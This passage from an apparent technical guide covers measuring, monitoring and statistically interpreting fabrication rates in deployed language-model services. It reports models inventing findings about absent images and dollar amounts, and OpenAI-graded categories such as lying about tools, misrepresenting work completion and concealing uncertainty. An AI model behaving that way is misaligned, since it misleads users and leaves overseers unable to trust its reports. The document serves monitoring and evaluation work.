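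An instruction about format may have a similar effect. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), which is mainly about what models learn of the visual world from text, gives an example. The researchers asked models which of four things was visible in an image that was not supplied, and told them to "answer with a single phrase". None of the eight printed answers, from seven models, mentions that there was no image, and five of them are "a person's arm". The example gives no rate, and nobody tried the same question without the instruction. Still, a template that requires a single phrase leaves the model little room to report a missing file.

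The content a model invents about an absent image follows patterns. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model reported diseases much more often than normal results, and some of the diseases were urgent, such as heart attacks and melanoma. A team might therefore first notice a failed upload because similar fabrications keep appearing in the output.

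Grading only the final answer would miss many invented image descriptions, because a response can rely on one and still reach the right answer. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six public tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, since models can often work out the answer from the question's text. One way to check for this is to rerun requests without their attachments. If the answers hardly change, the model probably wasn't relying on the attachments.

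A log that records only whether a file was attached will also miss cases where the wrong file was attached. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares models' answers when they are given the correct image, a blank image, or a genuine image of the right kind that belongs to another question. Models gave unfounded answers to 45% to 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image before special training, and to 3% to 18% after it. The trained models always declined when the image was blank, so the remaining unfounded answers came from wrong images. Training also made the models refuse some questions about correct images.

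Even the right image can lack the part that the question is about. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited an essential part out of each picture and asked models whether that part was visible. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.6V often answered that it was clearly visible, and tools for cropping the image or adjusting its contrast helped very little. A similar case in the invented service would be a contract that lost its last page in scanning. Its attachment flag, file type and number of characters would all look normal.

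### Three prompts on the same images

Few comparisons of request templates keep everything else the same. *HalluCXR* is a partial exception, because Wang and Li put the same three prompts to every model about every image. These are the shares of responses with an error:

| Model | One named finding | All findings | Possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 81.7% | 98.8% |
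| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| InternVL2 | 33.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

Error rates were 55 points lower on average when models were asked a yes/no question about one named finding than when they were asked for a full description, excluding BiomedCLIP, which does not generate text. Wang and Li recommend such questions as the most cost-effective first safeguard. But a yes/no question gives a model only one chance to be wrong, while a full description can be wrong on any of the 12 labels. BiomedCLIP's error rate also fell by more than 50 points, although it only matches images to a fixed list of findings and a prompt's wording cannot make it more careful. Most of the drop for the other models is probably also due to having fewer chances to be wrong.

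The mix of questions also makes some models look more accurate than they are. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions about one finding, so a model that always said yes would have an error rate of 21%. LLaVA-NeXT's error rate was 20.9%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to questions with the answers yes and no, was 50.0%, the same as a model that always said yes. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy was 52.7%. The two models with the lowest error rates in that column were therefore hardly using the images to answer.

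Comparing the other two prompts is fairer because both let the model mention any number of findings. Asking for diagnoses raised every text-generating model's error rate, by 1.4 to 17.1 points. Longer responses can't fully explain this, since InternVL2's were shorter when it suggested diagnoses. But an answer to a request for possible diagnoses should name conditions that may turn out to be absent, and a program that searches for the names of findings can easily count a reasonable suggestion as an invention. Wang and Li acknowledge that the prompt may invite speculation. A team comparing its own templates has to check that a flagged sentence means the same thing under each.

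### Stock phrases in the output

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports an association between "templates" and fabrication, but it uses the word for fabricated stock phrases that recur in the output, not for the template of a request.

Li and Liu trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and another on the same kind of writing plus 2,500 examples of financial questions and calculations. The original model and both trained versions summarised the same 240 financial texts. A program flagged summaries containing an amount of money that it could not trace to the source. It flagged about 5% of the original model's summaries, 83% of those from the version trained only on writing, and 91% of those from the version also trained on questions and calculations.

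In one example, the source said only that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated this correctly. Both trained versions gave a total revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, which is not in the source, and one gave growth of 13% and the other 11%. All three models received the same texts, so the difference must come from the training.

The researchers listed 14 phrases that kept coming back, such as "USD 3.3 billion" and "operating cash flow of USD". They then counted how many summaries the program had flagged, with and without a listed phrase:

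| Training | Flagged, with a listed phrase | Flagged, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Financial writing | 199 of 236 (84.3%) | 0 of 4 |
| Writing, questions and calculations | 202 of 207 (97.6%) | 16 of 33 (48.5%) |

The difference between 84.3% and zero is large, but the zero comes from only four summaries. The exact 95% confidence interval for 0 of 4 is 0% to 60%, which includes the other version's 48.5%. Li and Liu advise caution about such a small group.

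The main problem is that the association is partly true by definition, which a larger sample would not fix. Nine of the 14 phrases contain an amount in US dollars or lead up to one, and the program flags summaries that contain amounts not found in the source. A summary that includes "USD 3.3 billion" will therefore normally fail unless the source gives that figure. The phrases are a symptom of fabrication and can't be evidence of what caused it. They are still useful for detection, since a search for a few fixed strings would have found most of the affected summaries.

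The same study shows how a difference between short and long inputs can arise from something other than length. The 80 shortest inputs were tables full of figures, with a median of 38 tokens. The other 160 were narrative texts with a median of 87 tokens, most of which contained no absolute amounts. Length and the presence of figures therefore varied together, and Li and Liu did not formally compare inputs by length.

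Li and Liu report that the program flagged none of the original model's summaries of short inputs and 9.4% (15 of 160) of its summaries of longer ones. Almost all of this apparent effect of length consisted of false alarms on one kind of text. By the published rates, 14 of the 15 flagged summaries came from 40 excerpts from company filings that contained amounts of money. When Li and Liu checked such cases by hand, they found that the model had copied real amounts from the source in a format that the program failed to match.

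### What carries over between models and tasks

The direction of a result seems to carry over better than its size. In three of the comparisons above, the same change to the input had very different effects on different models:

| Change | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input of 200K tokens instead of 32K, no-answer questions | +0.7 points (Qwen3 4B) | +62.5 points (GLM 4.6) |
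| Possible diagnoses instead of a full description, text-generating models | +1.4 points (InternVL2) | +17.1 points (LLaVA-NeXT) |
| Financial texts without amounts instead of with them, the two trained versions | −1.7 points (writing, questions and calculations) | +27.5 points (writing only) |

Very long inputs had an effect in the same direction in all 11 models, but those were open-weight models available at the end of 2025, answering questions about artificial documents in English. Roig tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The size of the effect varies too widely to predict how a given model will behave, and even testing GLM 4.7 itself at 128K would have missed what happened to it at 200K. RIKER provides no evidence about inputs of a few thousand tokens, which are most of what many services handle.

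The finding with the broadest support is that models tend to answer questions about absent material. This appeared with both text and images, and in small open models as well as the leading commercial ones. How often it happens depends heavily on training and on the surrounding instructions, so the rate can change with a new model version or an edited template. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That should help with unclear requests, but a model must detect that something is missing before it can ask about it.

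Response length transfers poorly from one template to another as a predictor of fabrication, with an AUC of 0.449 for single findings. Lists of stock phrases also transfer poorly between versions of a model. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries from Li and Liu's first trained version and in 2% of those from the second, while "USD 1011 million" rose from 0% to 50%. A filter built on the first version's phrases would have missed the most common invented amount in the second.

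## Following the rates over time and across model releases

A failure rate from March may no longer hold in April, since users, templates and models all change. *Monitoring* means repeating the same measurement on a schedule, with a rule for when a new figure needs attention. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats it as a form of statistical process control, which factories have long used to watch for defects. The monitoring team picks a score, estimates its normal behavior and sets an alarm for lasting departures from it. A more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms.

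There is little evidence about how well this works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live use. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

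### Keeping the measurements comparable

Two rates are comparable only if the team measured both in the same way. That takes a fixed detector and a fixed sampling rule, such as 100 random outputs a day from each template. The team also needs a dated record of everything that could have moved the rate:

| Change | What to record | How to keep rates comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Template or system prompt | Full text before and after, time of release | Start a new series for that template |
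| Model or settings | Version named in the response, all settings | Run both versions on the same logged requests |
| Detector | Grading prompt, grading model, threshold | Run both detectors on the same outputs |
| Sampling | Rule, sample size, exclusions | Reweight the old samples or start a new series |
| Document collection | Date and extent of the update | Mark the date on the chart |

Detector changes are easy to overlook because the service being monitored hasn't changed. After OpenAI revised its graders, Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results on one set of tests to make them comparable with GPT-5.4's. A team that rents its grading model may not learn of a revision. It can check for changes by running the detector every week on the same few hundred old outputs. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual random variation, the detector has changed.

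That check can't show whether the detector works on new kinds of output, so people should keep labelling a small random sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts the prediction-powered approach described earlier for monitoring. In a test on question answering, the method's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

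### An alert worked through

Suppose the hypothetical document-question service has grown to 100 templates with equal traffic. Each day, a fast detector checks a random sample of 10,000 outputs for one kind of fabrication, quotations that do not appear in the document. Over a baseline period, 1.014% of outputs contained such a quotation.

The usual tool for following such a proportion is the *p-chart*. NCSS's *P Charts*, a software manual, divides the work into two phases. The team first estimates the normal rate from a baseline period, leaving out any days with a known fault, then compares each new day with limits based on that rate. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the standard formula:

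limits = *p̄* ± 3√[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*]

where *p̄* is the baseline rate and *n* the day's sample size. Here the standard error is 0.100 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.71% and 1.31%. According to Minitab's *Binomial Capability and Poisson Capability*, points fall outside such limits by chance 0.27% of the time, which for a daily chart means about once a year. A day below the lower limit also deserves a look, since a broken detector finds no fabrications.

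Suppose someone edits one template and its failure rate jumps from 1% to 20%. The template supplies 100 of the 10,000 outputs sampled each day, so its daily failures go from about 1 to about 20. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.19 percentage points, to about 1.20%, which is inside the limits. Random variation would still push the overall rate over the upper limit on roughly 15% of days, but the alert would not show which template caused the increase.

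Minitab also recommends a second test, which signals when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. In this example, it would take about 11 days on average to signal. A chart for the template alone would show the problem on the first day.

### The price of an alert for every slice

If each of the 100 templates has its own chart, and each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per day, there would be about two false alarms a week. The true number is much higher because the three-standard-error formula is inaccurate for small counts. For a template with 100 outputs a day and a 1% rate, the upper limit is just under 4%, so four failures trigger an alert. Four or more failures occur by chance on 1.8% of days, which across 100 such templates is nearly two false alarms a day.

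SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* derives limits from the exact binomial distribution instead, so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.3%. Under that rule, six or more failures trigger an alert, but the chart rarely detects a change less drastic than the edited template.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart does better by carrying evidence over from one day to the next. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, used it to follow the quality of hospital treatment. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. If *c*₀ is the normal failure rate and *c*₁ the rate that the team wants to detect, each output changes the sum by

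ln(*c*₁/*c*₀) after a failure, or ln[(1 − *c*₁)/(1 − *c*₀)] after a sound output

For rates of 1% and 2%, a failure adds 0.693 and a sound output subtracts 0.010, so about 68 sound outputs cancel one failure. At the normal rate there are 99 sound outputs for every failure, and the sum keeps returning to zero. At 2% there are only 49, and it climbs until it crosses the limit. All three rules catch the jump to 20% on the first day, but they differ greatly on a doubling:

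| Rule for each template (100 outputs a day) | False alarms a day, 100 templates | Average time to detect a rise from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more failures in a day | 1.8 | 7 days |
| Six or more failures in a day | 0.05 | 65 days |
| CUSUM, limit of about 6.1 | 0.05 | 14 days |

No chart works reliably on a very small slice. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with about 7, 42 and 105 cases a year. Most charts for the smallest hospitals gave no alarm within the year even when performance had deteriorated. At a normal failure rate of 1.25%, the smallest hospitals also had more false alarms than intended, because no available limit matched the chosen false-alarm rate. For a rarely used template, the team can draw a larger share of its outputs, count over a month or combine it with templates that share most of their text.

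Too many alerts make each one less useful. *AlertGuardian* (2026) examined a company with 200,000 alert rules across more than 200 cloud systems, including one system with 59,607 rules. Many rules used fixed thresholds so sensitive that normal fluctuations set them off, and engineers could miss a serious alert as a result. A team can limit the number of alerts by charting only the slices it would act on. It can also set two levels, as *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* does for hospitals, with an "alert" at the 5% level and an "alarm" at 0.02%. An alert might put a template on next week's reading list, while an alarm would call for someone to look at it immediately.

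False alarms also arise when rates normally vary more from day to day than the formula allows for. Employees may ask different questions on Mondays, and one badly scanned contract can produce thirty failures. With 10,000 outputs a day the limits are narrow, so this ordinary variation can often push the rate past them. Laney's correction, which the Jordanian study uses, expresses each day's rate as a number of standard errors from the baseline. It divides the average size of the change between successive days by 1.128 and multiplies the width of the limits by the result. If the average is 2.26 standard errors, the limits become twice as far apart, at 0.41% and 1.62%.

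In the hospital comparison, several of 41 institutions looked like outliers before a similar correction, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better. But wider limits can hide real problems if a recurring fault caused some of the variation in the baseline, so it makes sense to look for causes of the extra variation before allowing for it.

An alert shows that a rate has changed but not why. Naveed and colleagues found that the most commonly reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, was locating the cause among a system's components. The team can start with the record of changes, although a change made the day before an alert may not have caused it.

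### Forecasting the rates of a new model

Before releasing a new model, a team can also replay logged requests to estimate how it will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues give the most detailed public example. In *deployment simulation*, OpenAI draws random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The candidate model writes the next response. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the share of responses in each category is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grading prompts to the new model's real traffic to check the forecast.

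The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and conversations from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies' applications use the models. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with a file attached. The results therefore describe ordinary chats and provide no direct evidence about a service like the invented one, where employees attach documents.

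One category, Fabricated Facts, concerns invention directly, but it is much narrower than fabrication in general. It covers cases in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. An invention that the model gave no sign of doubting would not count. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
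|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying About Tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Claims Real-World Experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| Calculator Hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast of GPT-5.4's rate for Fabricated Facts was less than half of GPT-5.2's measured rate, but the actual rate rose by a fifth. The samples were far too large for chance to explain the error. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate. For Lying About Tools, which includes inventing results that a tool never returned, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

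### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across 60 combinations of category and model was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That threshold is still lower than the audit's threshold for unknown types.

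Williams and colleagues preregistered their main hypothesis, that the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the baseline, which was the previous model's rates. The test scored each forecast by how improbable the measured count would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

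This result depends heavily on a few common categories. The published scores put the simulation ahead overall if Fabricated Facts, its largest loss, is excluded, but it would have done much worse without Lying About Tools, its largest win. Twenty categories with such unequal influence are not enough to determine which method is better in general.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most for a release, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much. Selecting them afterwards also favours the simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each.

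A second comparison used OpenAI's usual test prompts, which had caused failures in earlier models. For disallowed content such as hate speech, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, and the test prompts did so in 7. There is no equivalent set of prompts for fabrication.

The history of the registration shows why a record of changes should include the forecasts themselves. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the measured rates. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for Fabricated Facts later turned out to have been miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the baseline look worse. After this and another correction, the p-value for the main hypothesis rose from 0.20 to 0.66.

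### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live service or because users send different requests after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these sources with an additional simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replayed conversations from its own deployment:

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own traffic, and GPT-5.4 live | The technical environment | Replay error |
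| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's traffic, and replaying its own | The conversations | Traffic error |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's traffic, and GPT-5.4 live | Both | Full forecast error |

The two errors can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions. In this study, the replay environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser mentioned earlier. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replays with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this.

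Any team with a log can run the first comparison before it changes models, by replaying recent requests with the live model and checking whether the failure rate matches the log. If the live rate is 1.0% and the replayed rate is 0.6%, the replay is missing something, perhaps a search tool or part of the system prompt, and a forecast for the new model would probably be too low as well. Comparing replays of the old and new models removes part of this bias if it affects both models similarly.

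Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because web pages and files change between the original request and the replay. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When this model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not distinguish them. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but it relies on a single judge, and OpenAI had repeatedly adjusted the simulator's instructions to fool that judge.

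Failure rates also changed while the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Among the most variable quarter of categories, the change between deployments was larger. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so some of the weekly variation may come from these changes rather than from users.

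Comparing the week before a release with the week after is not enough to judge the new model. If the invented service's rate usually moves between 0.9% and 1.2% from week to week, a change from 1.0% to 1.1% after a release is no evidence that the new model is worse. The team needs several weeks of data on each side, or to run both models on the same requests. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period but now think that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. One reason would be a gradual change in the mix of traffic.

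### The same test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

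*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in the rate.

Fabricated Facts is one of six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tool use and longer tasks, for which WildChat is a poor source of evidence. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Errors for the six categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme values probably account for much of this difference, since the average error over all eight misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6.

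Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning. When the grader worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But Fabricated Facts is especially hard to grade this way, because OpenAI defines the category by what the model's reasoning indicates about the truth of its answer. Without that reasoning, a grader can look for false statements but can't tell which ones the model had already recognised as false.

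## Why failure rates do not identify causes

A failure rate measures how often the requests that people actually sent failed. A causal claim is about how often the same requests would have failed if one thing about them had been different, which nobody observed. A team with accurate rates can still draw the wrong conclusion about causes in several ways. Most of these errors leave signs in the log, and most can be partly corrected.

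### A comparison that reverses

In the invented service's open-question template, long requests failed 1.5 times as often as short ones. The service also has an extraction template, which asks the model to copy out one item, such as a notice period. Employees sent 60,000 requests through it in the same month, mostly with long contracts attached:

| Template | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
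| Open questions | 720 of 36,000 (2.0%) | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) |
| Extraction | 12 of 6,000 (0.2%) | 162 of 54,000 (0.3%) |
| Both together | 732 of 42,000 (1.74%) | 282 of 58,000 (0.49%) |

Within each template, long requests fail 1.5 times as often as short ones, but when the templates are pooled, short requests fail 3.6 times as often as long ones. This reversal, called *Simpson's paradox*, occurs because each pooled rate is an average weighted by each template's share of the requests, and those shares differ between short and long requests. Open questions fail ten times as often as extractions at either length, and they make up 86% of the short requests but only 7% of the long ones, so the pooled comparison mostly reflects the difference between templates.

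The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known infections died in Italy than in China, but the share was higher in China within every age group. Pooling groups can also hide a difference completely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous contexts the model had become significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Mixing tasks probably also explains why longer queries looked safer overall to Watson and colleagues.

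A reversal may be present when one template differs from the others in both its failure rate and its share of long requests. If every template had the same share of long requests, no reversal could occur. A reversal is also impossible if the lowest failure rate for long requests in any template is above the highest for short requests. Here the lowest rate for long requests is 0.3% and the highest for short requests is 2.0%, so this second condition does not rule out a reversal.

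Full reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that estimate their probability at 3% or less, but questions whether the simulations' assumptions fit real data, which researchers can divide in many ways. Pooling more often exaggerates or shrinks a difference without changing its direction.

### Standardising to a common mix

The usual remedy is *standardisation*, which gives short and long requests the same mix of templates:

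standardised rate = sum over templates of (rate in the template × the template's share of all requests)

Open questions make up 40% of all requests and extractions 60%, so the standardised rate is 0.4 × 2.0% + 0.6 × 0.2% = 0.92% for short requests and 0.4 × 3.0% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 1.38% for long ones, which is again 1.5 times as high.

The standardised rates depend on the mix of templates the team chooses. With the short requests' mix, they would be 1.74% and 2.61%. The ratio stays the same only because it is the same in both templates. If long inputs doubled the failure rate in one template and had no effect in the other, the standardised ratio would depend on the mix too, so the rates for each template belong next to it. A template without long requests can't contribute to the comparison.

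A logistic regression with a term for the template can also adjust for the template, but adding that term can change the coefficient for request length even when the template did not distort the comparison. Suppose that two templates receive the same number of requests, and half of each template's requests are long. Long requests raise the failure rate from 20% to 50% in one template and from 50% to 80% in the other. The odds ratio is 4 in each template, but the pooled rates of 35% and 65% give an odds ratio of only 3.4, even though the difference is 30 percentage points in all three comparisons. The change is negligible when failure rates are near 1%.

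### When the traffic mix changes

The same arithmetic can mislead a team that follows the total over time. Suppose that the open-question template's share of requests falls from 40% to 20%, while both templates get 25% worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 40% of requests, 2.10% fail | 20% of requests, 2.63% fail |
| Extraction | 60% of requests, 0.29% fail | 80% of requests, 0.36% fail |
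| Total | 1.01% | 0.82% |
| Total at the old mix | 1.01% | 1.27% |

The total falls by a fifth even though every part of the service has become worse. A team that had just edited the system prompt might credit the edit with an improvement. The total can also rise when no part has become worse. If the share of open questions rose from 40% to 60% and neither template changed, the total would rise to 1.38%. With 10,000 sampled outputs a day, that exceeds the control chart's upper limit of 1.31%, so engineers would look for a fault that did not exist.

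A team can detect this by charting each template's share of traffic beside its failure rate, and can correct for it by reporting the overall failure rate at a fixed mix. It can also split the change in the overall rate between the mix and the template rates. Changing the mix first attributes −0.36 points to the mix and +0.16 to the worsening rates, while changing the rates first gives −0.45 and +0.25. Neither order is more correct, so analysts often average the results, which here gives −0.41 and +0.21.

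A fixed mix adjusts only for shifts between the slices that the team has defined. If employees start asking harder questions through the same template, that template's failure rate will rise, and so will the standardised total. A new template has no share in the old mix, so the team has to report it separately or choose a new reference month.

### Confounding

A *confounder* influences both a feature and the failure rate, and can create or hide an association between them. The template does this in the pooled comparison. Employees choose it according to what they want to know, and it goes with both the length of the request and the chance of a fabrication. Other likely confounders could make long requests look worse than they are:

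| Confounder | How it could produce the gap | Sign in the log | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Hard questions tend to come with long documents | The gap shrinks among questions of one kind | Have people rate difficulty from the request alone, before they see the answer |
| Customer or department | One department sends long, badly scanned contracts | A few senders account for most failures | Compare long and short requests from the same sender |
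| Retrieval quality | An old archive holds the longest documents and has a poor search index | Failures coincide with low relevance scores | Log the retrieved passages and compare requests that got the right ones |
| Serving route | The provider sends long requests to different servers | The gap differs by platform or starts on a particular date | Log the route and compare requests that took the same one |

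None of these remedies corrects for a confounder that nobody recorded. The 1.5-fold gap within each template can't be due to the template, but it could still be due to the detector errors described earlier or to difficulty. Suppose that length has no effect, and that in the open-question template hard questions fail 6% of the time and easy ones 1%. If 20% of the short requests and 40% of the long ones are hard, the failure rates are exactly 2.0% for short requests and 3.0% for long ones. A larger log would measure the gap more precisely but would not show what caused it.

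A team can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a gap in failure rates, though only for confounders that someone thinks of. If hard requests failed twice as often as easy ones, and 20% of the short requests were hard, then 80% of the long ones would have to be hard for difficulty alone to explain why long requests fail 1.5 times as often as short ones. If people read a few hundred requests and judge that about a third of the long ones are hard, a twofold effect of difficulty can't explain the whole gap.

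### One table, two explanations

Suppose that the team also records whether the application retrieved the right passages from each document. For open questions it finds this:

| Passages retrieved | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 288 of 28,800 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,400 (1.0%) |
| Wrong ones | 432 of 7,200 (6.0%) | 96 of 1,600 (6.0%) |
| All | 720 of 36,000 (2.0%) | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) |

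Document length makes no difference to the failure rate once retrieval is held constant. One possible explanation is that the badly indexed archive happens to contain long documents. In that case length does not cause fabrications, and splitting the contracts into shorter files would not change the failure rate. The other is that a long document contains more passages, so the search picks the wrong ones more often. Length would then cause fabrications by making retrieval errors more common, and shorter files would reduce the rate from 3% to 2%.

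In the second case retrieval is a *mediator*, meaning that the feature has its effect through it, so adjusting for it removes the effect the team wants to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that statistics alone can't tell a confounder from a mediator, because the two arrangements can produce exactly the same data. To tell them apart here, someone has to know how the search works, or split some of the documents and replay the requests.

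The timing of events doesn't settle the matter either, because in both explanations the document's length is fixed before the search runs. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, makes the same point about birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure. Adult weight can't affect birth weight, which comes first, but genes may influence both. If they do, adjusting for adult weight removes confounding. If birth weight instead affects blood pressure partly through adult weight, the same adjustment hides part of its effect. Arah concludes that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted figures requires background knowledge, and that the size or direction of the two estimates doesn't help.

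The best-known case of Simpson's paradox is open to the same question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.52% of the men who applied for graduate study and 30.35% of the women. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which develops a method for splitting such differences into contributions, attributes the gap to composition, since women and men applied to departments at different rates. But an applicant's choice of department is a mediator between gender and admission. A comparison within departments tests whether the departments treated applicants equally, but it leaves out whatever led women to apply more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

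### Adjustments that add bias

Putting every logged feature into the regression can introduce bias, even though one of those features may be a confounder that needs adjusting for. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) works through 17 arrangements of variables and shows that some adjustments create bias where there was none. Adjusting for a mediator is one example, but even a feature that is fixed before the model answers can be a bad control.

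Suppose that employees can mark a request as urgent. Cautious employees mark every request and attach whole contracts, so their requests are long. Other employees attach short extracts and mark only unusual questions. In both groups, 20% of requests are unusual questions. These fail 6% of the time and ordinary ones fail 1% of the time, regardless of length, so short and long requests both fail 2% of the time overall. Among marked requests, however, the short ones are all unusual and fail 6% of the time, while the long ones still fail 2% of the time. A team that studied only marked requests would wrongly conclude that short length causes failures.

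Epidemiologists call this *M-bias*, after the shape of its diagram. The example is extreme because the mark depends completely on two traits. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, show that in linear models M-bias tends to be small compared with the bias from an omitted confounder. Small departures from the exact M arrangement also tend to increase confounding faster than M-bias. They conclude that adjusting for a given variable is generally the better choice. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar view of the simulations, except when dependencies are strong and relations are non-linear. It adds that the rule for selecting cases can cause the same bias, even without adjustment.

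A second mistake is to adjust for a variable that affects only the feature. Suppose one office's software cuts every attachment to ten pages. The resulting variation in request length is unrelated to difficulty, which makes it the most informative variation in the log. Adjusting for the office discards that variation, so a larger share of the remaining differences in length is related to difficulty. In linear models, this amplifies any existing bias.

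A team with a log would probably do best to adjust for features that plausibly influence failures and leave out anything that length could have changed. It can then add or remove each doubtful feature and check whether the estimate changes. A large change means that the conclusion depends on an assumption about causes, which the team should state.

### Conditioning on the output

Comparing only answers of equal length is risky, as noted earlier, and so is selecting answers by any other property of the output. Suppose the team checks only answers that cite a clause number, because its detector for invented clauses works on those. It compares precise questions with vague ones:

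| | Precise questions | Vague questions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers that cite a clause | 800 | 100 |
| Invented clauses | 10 | 10 |
| Rate among answers that cite a clause | 1.25% | 10% |
| Rate among all requests | 1% | 1% |

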